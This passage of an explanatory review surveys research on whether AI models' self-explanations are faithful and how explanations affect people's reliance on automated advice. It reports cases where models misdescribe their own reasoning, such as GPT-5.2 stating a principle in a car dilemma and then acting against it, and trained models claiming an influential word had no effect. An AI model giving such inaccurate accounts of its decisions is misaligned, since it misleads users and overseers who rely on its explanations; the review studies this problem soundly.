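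Kalyvas and colleagues then asked the models to identify the key reasons for their decision before editing the text. The edits were smaller and matched the human markings better, but they reversed the decision less often. A reviewer who judged the explanations by eye would probably have preferred these edits, although they were less faithful.

A successful edit shows only that the stated change reverses the decision. Model A's applicant could also have got the loan with low debt, so the sentence about her late payment is true but incomplete.

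### Training a model to mention what mattered

If a program can score mentions, developers can use the score to train a model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. They made sure half of the insertions changed the decision, since a model could otherwise get most of the rewards by never mentioning any.

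Training on labeled examples made the models better at recognizing influence. The correlation between a model's yes/no answers and the true influence of random words rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the trained models explained their decisions, they still failed to mention the influence, and often wrote that the word had no effect.

Reinforcement learning changed the explanations. With random words, the Phi-CCT reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen, up from near zero before training. With hints, the reported values are 0.664 and 0.607. The same two figures appear in the paper for the earlier training on labeled examples, so one pair may be a copying error.

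The models learned a fairly narrow skill. Llama, trained only on random words, showed some transfer to hints, scoring 0.18, while Qwen showed none. So a lender that trained its model with random words could not assume that the explanations would mention a branch manager's opinion.

The gains may also be smaller than they look. Before the training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered, and they didn't update the labels afterwards. They acknowledge that training may have shifted the model's decisions toward the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning an irrelevant word but gives the reader less context.

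### Predicting a language model's next answer

Simulatability tests don't require anyone to decide in advance which word an explanation should mention. Hong and Roth used one to compare self-explanations with verbalized attributions. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from a collection about Wikipedia passages, each pair about a single passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the model could say so.

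Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions. The language model GPT-5-mini predicted each model's second answer from the passage, both questions and the model's first answer, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's second answer.

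| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with that sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with the most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

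The predictor already had the passage, so the template with the sentence only pointed to part of it. Quoting the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Single words were almost useless, probably because a word such as "founded" means little without its sentence. The fluent rewrite had to fit the same attribution results into one concise sentence, and it may have lost the wording that helped the predictor.

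Hong and Roth repeated the test on Llama's explanations with another predictor, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning before the answer again produced the largest gain, 17.9 points, and the template with the sentence again did best among the attributions. In a different test, Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the original ones, with or without explanations as extra training material. Only reasoning before the answer consistently helped, so the templates' advantage may depend on having a predictor that can look back at the passage.

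#### Swapping explanations between models

Hong and Roth had the predictor use one model's reasoning to guess another model's answers, to test how much of the gain from reasoning is specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning still gave an average gain of 18.2 points when the predictor guessed other models' answers, compared with 24.0 when it guessed Llama's own.

But these two figures come from predicting different models, and some models are easier to predict than others, so it is fairer to keep the predicted models the same. When the predictor had to guess Mistral's and Qwen's answers, seeing those models' own reasoning produced an average gain of 20.3 points, and seeing Llama's reasoning produced a gain of 18.2. By this measure, about nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the text.

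One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. After reading in the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the predictor correctly switched to "no answer." Any careful reader of the passage could have written that reasoning. In another example, the predictor abandoned a correct guess because of the reasoning.

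#### An opposite result with photographs

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tested eight models that answer questions about photographs and found that explanations written after the answer were more faithful than reasoning written before it. The researchers built about 5,300 test pairs from about 3,400 photographs, using an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from the second picture in each pair. They correlated how far a model's probabilities shifted with whether its explanations mentioned the object. The average correlation was 0.30 for explanations after the answer and 0.20 for reasoning before it on one dataset, and 0.26 and 0.13 on the other. The correlation was higher for explanations after the answer for every model on both datasets.

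This doesn't contradict Hong and Roth's result, because the two tests measure different things. Useful facts about a passage raise a predictor's accuracy but don't count toward a correlation. Reasoning that lists everything in a photograph may help a predictor but give little information about which object mattered.

Part of the gap may also be noise. To check, the researchers had the editor redraw the photograph in 500 test cases without removing anything. For the one model they tested this way, redrawing changed 8.0% of the answers when the model reasoned first and 3.6% when it answered first, compared with 13.8% and 9.4% when an object was removed. When the model reasoned first, redrawing alone therefore changed more than half as many answers as removing an object did. Whether an explanation mentions the removed object can't predict changes caused by redrawing, so these changes would lower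 the correlation even for accurate explanations.

### People predicting a model from saliency maps

Hong and Roth used a language model as the predictor, and people may use explanations differently. Most studies with people have tested saliency maps and found small gains or none.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar photographs and see whether the network had succeeded or failed on them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about, since that might have given away the answer. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and the others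 55.1%. If the maps had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 22, so the evidence for this small gain is weak.

The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When asked which features the network responded to, participants with maps gave answers that were 84% parts of the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Those without maps more often mentioned the background or the color. Knowing that the network responds to ears may not help much with a new photograph, where the ears are smaller or face another way. Both groups overestimated how often the network would be right and did worse than chance on the photographs it got wrong.

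In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), people with experience in machine learning predicted whether a network that detects buses and trains would change its answer after part of a photograph was blurred. They were right 56.9% of the time without saliency maps. With maps from Grad-CAM or a similar method, accuracy was between 58.3% and 65.3%. The researchers also drew artificial maps designed to reveal the answer, but even these didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

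The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each accuracy figure had a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the study would have missed an effect the size of the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found. But the participants' comments suggest that the maps could distract them. Blurring rarely turned a "no bus or train" answer into a "yes," and 83% of participants without maps noticed this, compared with only 12.5% of those with the ordinary maps. One participant with maps developed a theory about the angle of the vehicle instead.

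Neither study tested written explanations, so these results don't show that they work better than maps for people. The problems also don't come only from technical failures of attribution methods, since the artificial maps didn't depend on one.

### The case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that researchers have been too pessimistic about self-explanations because they looked mainly for failures. It tested 18 models, including the leading ones of early 2026, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases came from real records, such as those of patients with possible heart disease or people in the 1994 US census. The cases in each pair differed in at most two facts. The model being tested decided the first case and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted its decision on the second case, with and without seeing the explanation.

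The predictors were often right without help, which left little room for improvement. The study therefore reports the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalized gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 6/20, or 30%. All 18 models' explanations raised accuracy on average, with normalized gains of 11% to 37% and plain gains of 4 to 11 percentage points.

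The study also swapped explanations between models that had made the same decision on the first case. In all five model families, normalized gain was higher with a family's own explanations than with those of other families, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. The GPT-5 family's gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other families. The Gemma 3 family had the smallest difference, at 35.0% and 33.2%.

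According to the study, this is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The effect seems real but small. Explanations from other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain, close to the nine-tenths in Hong and Roth's experiment. Any good model that would have made the same decision can therefore provide most of what a self-explanation adds to prediction.

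Results varied widely around the average, with a normalized gain of 43% for a set of diabetes records but only 6% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to the principle it had stated.

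Outside the moral dilemmas, the study found little sign that models mislead mainly about sensitive subjects. When models guessed people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changing their sex or race.

### Whether good predictions show that an explanation is faithful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats better predictions as evidence of faithfulness. But an explanation can predict well while naming the wrong facts, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail rules did. This can happen when the test cases don't separate those facts from the ones the model uses.

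Suppose that 19 out of 20 applicants with a late payment also have high debt. The explanation "Model A refuses everyone with a late payment" is false, but it correctly predicts 19 of every 20 decisions about these applicants. A tester who sampled ordinary applicants would rarely see a file with a late payment and low debt, but one who created such files would quickly find the error.

The study does give a good reason for using real records. Artificial changes can produce impossible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, and a model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally behaves. Limiting the difference to two facts also helps, because pairs that differ only in debt will sometimes occur even if debt and late payments usually go together. But the more closely two facts are linked in the records, the fewer such pairs a tester will find.

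Hong and Roth claim less for their own results, treating simulatability as a measure of usefulness and noting that an explanation can improve predictions and still be unfaithful. I think the swapping experiments support their caution. If another model's explanation helps nearly as much, most of the gain can't be evidence that the first model described its own process. The small extra gain from a model's own explanations is better evidence of self-knowledge, though it could also come from a similar style or background knowledge.

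### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, including those that change the input, don't suit self-explanations. Tests that change the input assume that a changed answer is a response to the tester's change. But a language model may give different answers to the same input on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. If any extra word in that position would have led the lender's model to refuse, it is misleading to blame "hastily," and an explanation that leaves the word out may be no less faithful.

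Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that language models don't always rely on the input. A model may still label a review as positive after a tester deletes every word that expresses an opinion. The unchanged label doesn't prove that the deleted words were irrelevant to the original decision. The researchers accept, however, that it could also be evidence against an explanation that named those words.

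Some studies have tried to measure these problems. Siegel and colleagues always used the model's most probable output, which removes most of the variation between runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran two models repeatedly to find out how well a perfect predictor could do. For Qwen3-32B, random variation limited the normalized gain to 78%, and the explanations achieved 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91% and the explanations achieved 35%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. The redrawn photographs similarly tested sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and there the problem was larger.

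*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a deeper objection, summarized by Cheah and colleagues, that many of these tests compare the model's outputs with each other, so they measure self-consistency and don't examine the process inside the model. The paper's own method compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. This brings the explanation closer to the model's computation, but the method relies on feature attributions and so has their weaknesses too.

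The objection applies more strongly to a good result than to a bad one. GPT-5.2's two answers about the car show that its stated principle was wrong, without anyone needing to look inside the model. If the two answers had agreed, the principle might still have played no part in the decision.

An average score over thousands of cases is of limited use to the refused applicant, because her explanation may be one of the misleading ones. The lender can check her explanation directly if it makes a specific claim. If the letter says she would have got the loan without the late payment, an employee can delete the late payment from her file and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. The employee can't test a vague sentence such as "her overall financial profile raised concerns" this way, because it doesn't identify anything to delete.

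## What each form does to people's decisions

Most people who receive automated advice read the explanation and decide without running the model again to test it. A loan officer who reads why Model A refused an applicant may like the explanation, feel that she understands the model, trust the model more, or make a better decision. Any of these can happen without the others, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

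The main risk to people's decisions is overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting advice that is right. An explanation that only makes people agree more often reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. To improve decisions reliably, an explanation has to help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

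*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text and saliency maps directly. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice with no explanation, with a saliency map, with a natural-language explanation, or with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

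The participants thought they were working with four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced all the advice. Grad-CAM supplied the maps. A text generator trained on hospital radiology reports wrote the sentences, using the image and the predicted finding. Participants saw the conditions in random order with three-minute breaks between them, and the best 20% earned double pay.

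Afterwards, the participants ranked the four supposed models. The last row of the table shows how long they took over each X-ray.

| | Text | Text and map | No explanation | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.85 | 2.05 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Ranked first | 39% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| Ranked last | 2% | 9% | 48% | 41% |
| Seconds per X-ray | 42.8 | 43.1 | 36.0 | 39.6 |

On average, participants also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

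Participants' decisions didn't match these preferences. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map alone. They agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when it gave text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types.

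A simple calculation shows how a loss like this can disappear from the average. If an explanation changes how often people agree with the advice, then

Change in accuracy = (share of right advice × extra agreement with right advice) − (share of wrong advice × extra agreement with wrong advice)

If text explanations make people agree with right advice 3 percentage points more often and with wrong advice 7 points more often, the effects on accuracy cancel when the advice is right 70% of the time, because 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by 2 points. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might then conclude that the explanations were helping, even though its doctors were catching fewer of the system's mistakes.

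#### Right and wrong explanations

An explanation can contain true statements and still accompany wrong advice, so Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate from 1 to 7 how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This rating doesn't measure faithfulness. The researchers then labelled the higher-rated half of the explanations correct and the other half incorrect.

When the advice was wrong, correct text explanations did the most harm. They made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation led participants to agree.

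When the advice was right, participants who saw incorrect text were 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw an incorrect map and 5.7 points more accurate than those who saw an incorrect combination. The difference probably has the same cause as the overreliance. People tended to agree with the text whatever its quality, which helped them here because the advice was right.

Text and maps together worked best when the advice and the explanation were both right or both wrong. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation, 7.1 points more than with text alone and 4.5 points more than with a map alone. They seem to have taken errors in the explanation as a sign that the advice was wrong too.

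The combination of a text explanation and a map lost its advantage when the explanation was correct and the advice was wrong, or the reverse. In those cases, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the combination, a drop just short of statistical significance, and by 4.9 points with a map alone. So adding a map to every explanation would help only if the system's explanations were usually wrong when its advice was.

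The study was large for one with medical participants, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But they made many comparisons, and most of the differences are between 4 and 10 points, so a few of the smaller ones may be due to chance. The losses of 7.3 and 6.2 points are relative to other explanations, so they don't by themselves show that text is worse than no explanation. Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that an online task can't fully reproduce clinical work and that they didn't follow participants over time. A doctor who used the text every day might learn to distrust it or might stop reading it.

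### Preference without a test of decisions

Several newer studies confirm that people like explanations in words, but offer less evidence on whether the words help. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first asked ten people how they recognize fake product reviews. The interviewees distrusted long, elaborate or promotional reviews and tended to trust plain wording that mixed praise with complaints. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for a large language model, which explained why a review was real or fake. One explanation was that the reviewer had called the same product a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son.

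In the main study, 166 people compared such explanations with the reviews themselves, in which a feature-attribution method had colored the influential words. They answered on a scale from −2, much better with highlighting, to +2, much better with language. The averages favored language on every question:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
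| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The answers behind these six apparent advantages were almost interchangeable. The correlation between satisfaction and ease of understanding was 0.99, and between trust and help with the decision it was 0.96. People who liked the text rated it highly on nearly everything, and only mental effort was clearly separate. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and treat the order of the qualities as provisional.

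The rating for how much the explanations helped with the decision also doesn't show that people made better decisions. The researchers didn't test whether participants became better at spotting fake reviews, or whether the text described what the classifier had done. They prompted the language model to judge the review using the cues from the interviews, then to write a convincing and trustworthy explanation. The text could therefore stay the same whatever the classifier had relied on, as it could with the generators trained on human explanations.

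Familiar cues can also be wrong. One interviewee believed that fake reviews were long and polished until she learned from the system's classifications that some weren't. An explanation based on that belief would have pleased her but left her mistaken.

Highlighting also did poorly in the comparison. Naveed and colleagues point out that real and fake reviews use much the same words, so single words can't explain much. In a film review, by contrast, a word like "dreadful" is self-explanatory. Some participants wanted short text combined with a few highlighted words, similar to the combination that worked best on X-rays when the explanation and advice matched.

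### Felt understanding and trust

People may also say that they understand a chart better after reading about it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people and seven charts, including SHAP plots, a LIME chart, partial dependence plots and a heatmap over a circuit board. Each participant saw every chart twice, once without text and once beside a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text named the type of chart and the task of the model it depicted, then explained how to interpret the chart.

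After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from an average of 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 other people and text written by GPT-4o gave similar results, with gains of 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

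The researchers also examined whether people trusted the model more because they felt they understood it. Each additional point of felt understanding went with 0.68 points of additional trust. Multiplying this by the average gain in understanding gives 0.35 × 0.68 ≈ 0.24 points, nearly all of the 0.26-point gain in trust. However, the researchers didn't vary understanding independently of the text, so a general liking for the text, like the one in the fake-review study, could have raised both ratings.

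Some of the text also gave readers a reason to trust the system that wasn't in the chart. The prompt required GPT-5.6 Sol to include accuracy improvements from the original studies, so the text about the circuit board included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. Of the seven charts, this one had the largest gain in felt understanding, 0.53 points. Part of the increase in trust may therefore come from favorable accuracy figures rather than a clearer account of the chart.

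Participants made no decisions that could be right or wrong, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

#### Better comprehension and lower trust

How well people understand a model when tested can have the opposite effect to how well they feel they understand it. In a series of studies reported in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), 818 non-experts saw charts from SHAP, LIME and three other tools explaining models that approved or refused loans. They answered factual questions, such as which feature had the most predictive power for a decision, and rated how far they would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves or for other people.

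Many of the models were biased, and people trusted these models less when they saw charts that they understood better. Perceived bias explained most of this link, because people who understood a chart were more likely to notice that the model treated applicants unfairly. An explanation should lower trust in an unfair model, and a chart that always raised trust when people understood it better would be a poor tool for finding such models.

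The researchers then changed the models and the charts separately. Making a model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart, so that people noticed less of the model's bias, raised trust by 0.19. A lender could thus get more than two-fifths of the increase in trust that a fairer model would bring without treating any applicant more fairly.

Kaufman and colleagues left out tools that explain a decision only in text, so their study doesn't show how such explanations would compare. It does show that the wrong design can score higher on a survey about trust, even without persuasive wording.

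### Why people accept wrong advice

According to one of the two main accounts of overreliance, fluent text persuades people because it sounds like a competent person giving reasons. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants may have agreed with text more often because its language is assertive or human-like. The high ratings for text in the other studies are consistent with this account.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave the other account in 2022, arguing that people check a system's advice when checking takes little effort and skip it when it takes too much. Suppose the loan officer believes that 5% of Model A's refusals are wrong, and that she will spend an hour handling complaints for each wrong refusal she accepts. Each refusal she accepts unchecked will then lead to an average of 3 minutes handling complaints. She will check if a link opens the payment record in 20 seconds, but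 not if she has to spend 10 minutes asking another branch for it. On this account, how well the explanation is written matters only if it changes her 5% estimate.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review a system that judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction used. Each participant saw eight claims with the system's verdict and a certainty figure. Checking was very easy because the evidence was one click away, in two documents from which the researchers had removed the source names. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

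One group of participants read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which described where the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the certainty figure. A second group read an explanation of the verdict. The third group read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the figure, for example that the system had judged the claim false with 31% certainty.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Verdict and figure only |
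|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Reported using the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the system's verdicts, whether right or wrong. The two groups given real explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts than the group without one, which suggests that fluent text does not always cause overreliance. The researchers had hoped that explaining uncertainty would lead people to accept fewer wrong verdicts, but the 4-point difference from the bare figure could easily be chance. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

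The certainty figure may have had more influence. Participants accepted 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But each claim had its own certainty figure, so some of this gap may be due to differences between the claims.

The sentence in the bottom row of the table only repeated the verdict and figure, so it served as a placebo. People still rated it 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, and the real explanations scored only 0.28 and 0.42 points higher. A lender that tested a refusal letter without such a comparison might take a rating of 5 as a success.

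#### How far the evidence separates the two accounts

Warren and colleagues' results fit the account based on effort, but they don't prove it. Everyone had the documents, so the study had no group for whom checking took a lot of effort. It could also have missed small differences between the groups. And participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a loan officer who sets a refusal aside has to spend time on it.

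The text did reduce checking. Readers of either real explanation opened fewer documents than the group without one, probably because the explanation had already summarized them. Checking less did no measurable harm when the summary came with the evidence and people could open a document if something looked wrong. It might do more harm when the evidence is elsewhere. Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources.

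Both accounts may be partly right. Fluent text may persuade people that they don't need to check, which matters more when checking takes effort.

The X-ray study is harder to interpret. The image was on the screen in every condition, so looking at it took only seconds, but a student who couldn't recognize a partly collapsed lung would learn little from it. A map may have made the text easier to check by showing which part of the lung to examine. Participants given both took only 0.3 seconds longer per X-ray than those given text alone.

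The maps may simply have made the system look unreliable, since participants rated the model with maps so poorly. Adding a map would then make people agree less with the advice, whether it was right or wrong, which could explain the lower overreliance with text and maps together. Lower agreement can't fully explain the 7.1-point gain over text alone when the explanation and advice were both right or both wrong, because those cases include right advice that people needed to agree with. The map must have helped at least some participants judge the explanation.

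Numbers, like words, can persuade people. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even though they couldn't see where these came from. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. A loan officer may therefore accept "−20 for late payment" as readily as a well-written sentence.

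Text explanations do not always mislead people. Truss and colleagues also cite a radiology study in which explanations from a language model improved diagnostic accuracy. But the study compared them with having no language model, so the gain may have come from the model's advice as much as from its explanations.

To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to vary the wording independently of the effort needed to check the explanation. For example, loan officers could receive the same facts about a refusal as fluent prose or as a plain list, with the payment record either one click away or at another branch.

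### Ways to reduce overreliance

If effort matters, a lender can reduce overreliance by putting the evidence beside the explanation. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened one. In the first trials, people were so interested in the documents that they largely ignored the system's advice, and the researchers had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to get them to consider it. For Model A, the letter could show the date and amount of the late payment next to the sentence that mentions it, so the officer would notice if the bank had recorded it by mistake.

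Warren and colleagues describe two other remedies, which change when or how the advice appears. In cognitive forcing, a person must make her own decision before seeing the system's. In evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each possible outcome without recommending one. A loan officer would then see the high debt listed as a reason to refuse and the longer job tenure, if the applicant had it, as a reason to approve. Both methods make people think about the case, but they also take up more of the officer's time on applications that are rightly refused.

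#### Quality scores beside the explanation

Sometimes the reader can't inspect the evidence. A blind person who asks a language model about a photograph, for example, has only its answer and explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to help such readers by adding scores for the quality of the explanation.

In one of their examples, the question was what time of day a photograph showed. The model answered "noon," although the correct answer was "afternoon." It mentioned a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its highest point. Without the photograph, this sounds reasonable. The researchers calculated two scores:

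1. Visual fidelity is the share of the details in the explanation that a second model confirms by looking at the photograph. Here it was 0.50, because the second model didn't confirm the claim about the shadows.
2. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. A program estimates how strongly the explanation supports each one, then divides the support for the model's answer by the total.

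The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98, "afternoon" at 0.72 and "morning" at 0.01, while "dawn" added almost nothing. Contrastiveness was therefore

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57

The explanation mentioned the clock but not the time it showed, so it gave little reason to rule out the afternoon. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57 ≈ 0.29, which is low enough that the reader should be careful.

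He and colleagues tested the scores on people who saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the photograph. In each condition, 30 participants gave 300 judgments per dataset on whether the answer was correct. On the main set of questions, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. Overreliance fell by 15.4 points and underreliance by 5.3, so the scores helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just make them more suspicious.

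A group that saw random scores did worse than the groups with real scores, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing a number. People performed about equally well whether the researchers labeled the same figure "AI confidence" or gave it the other score's name. How closely the scores matched the model's actual accuracy accounted for about 60% of the variation in participants' accuracy between the scores tested.

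Since people followed the number without needing to know what it measured, they would probably follow a bad one too. He and colleagues acknowledge that users might rely too much on the scores. On a set of questions asked by blind people, the product score was slightly lower on average for GPT-4o's right answers than for its wrong ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to an answer key that marked some valid answers as wrong.

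The second model had access to the photograph, so the scores also contain information that the explanation lacks. Much of the improvement may come from this extra information, and people who could see the photograph might benefit less. The accuracy figures exclude cases in which participants answered "unsure," and the participants were not drawn from the blind and low-vision users the method is meant to help.

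Participants were more accurate and overrelied less when they read which details the second model had confirmed and which it hadn't than when they saw only the fidelity score. For contrastiveness, however, participants were less accurate with descriptions of the competing answers than with the score. A useful description for the loan officer would be "The bank statement confirms the high debt but shows no late payment," because she would then know which part of the refusal to question.

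## Causal explanations and the choice of which cause to name

Model A refused the applicant because she had a late payment and high debt, because the lender had set the pass mark at 60 instead of 30, and because she applied this month instead of waiting until she had paid off her debt. If any one of these had been different, she would have got the loan. Miller reports that people rarely, if ever, expect a complete list of causes, and that they pick one or two and treat those as the explanation. Whoever writes the refusal letter must also choose which causes to name, so two accurate letters can give the applicant different ideas of what went wrong and who is at fault.

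### Why this outcome and not another

People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer names a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. One of his examples is paresis, a disease that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why Jones got paresis rather than Smith, if Smith never had syphilis, but not why Jones got it when most people with syphilis do not.

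The right answer for the applicant therefore depends on whom she compares herself with. Suppose her brother has a late payment and short job tenure, but low debt, and the lender approved his loan because Model A gave him 65 points. Compared with him, she was refused because of her high debt. Suppose a colleague has high debt and short tenure, but no late payment, and also got a loan with 65 points. Compared with the colleague, she was refused because of her late payment. Short tenure also separates her from someone with a clean file, but it can't explain the refusal because it never changes Model A's decision.

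Choosing a baseline for an attribution is the numerical version of choosing which cause to name, so a different baseline gave the applicant different Shapley values.

A letter can also accurately explain the wrong contrast. "You scored 35 instead of 40 because of your short time in the job" is true of Model A, but the applicant wanted to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it.

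### Why people name the abnormal cause

People sometimes name only one of two equally necessary causes. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe describe a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. People were much more willing to call the red wire the cause, although preventing either contact would have prevented the short circuit.

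Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people look for a cause by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that they more readily imagine something abnormal being normal than the reverse. Something may be abnormal because it is rare, breaks a rule or isn't working as designed. They consider this habit useful, since the abnormal part is often the best thing to fix. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues instead that people want to blame someone and so exaggerate the causal role of whoever behaved badly. His account can't easily explain why people name an object, such as a misplaced wire, as the cause, but the desire to blame may strengthen the tendency to pick the abnormal cause when one of the causes is a person's conduct.

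Model A's refusal works like the short circuit because it needs both a late payment and high debt. A loan officer would probably call the late payment the cause at a branch where most customers have high debt and few pay late, and the debt the cause at a branch with the opposite pattern. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a mathematical definition of causation and then refines it to account for what is normal or typical, because normality is known to affect which causes people name.

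A developer could build the same preference into a program that writes refusal letters. The letters would probably sound natural, but they might give poor advice. The late payment may be the more unusual of the two marks against the applicant, but she can't undo it, whereas she may be able to pay off her debt within a year.

### An experiment with colliding balls

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues tested how people make causal judgments in *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgments for Physical Events* (2021). Participants watched short animations in which one ball struck another, and the second ball then went through a gate or missed it. They rated how much the first ball had caused the second to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. In a preliminary study, the researchers also collected ratings of what would have happened without the first ball, and these closely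 matched the causal ratings.

Both ratings could depend on how the collision looked, so the match alone doesn't show that people think about the alternative. The researchers therefore made pairs of animations in which the balls moved and collided in exactly the same way but something else in the scene differed, such as an obstacle that the second ball would have run into if the first had not struck it. Participants gave very different ratings to the two animations in a pair.

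The researchers' model explains these ratings with a probability:

Difference made by a cause = P(the outcome changes when the cause is removed)

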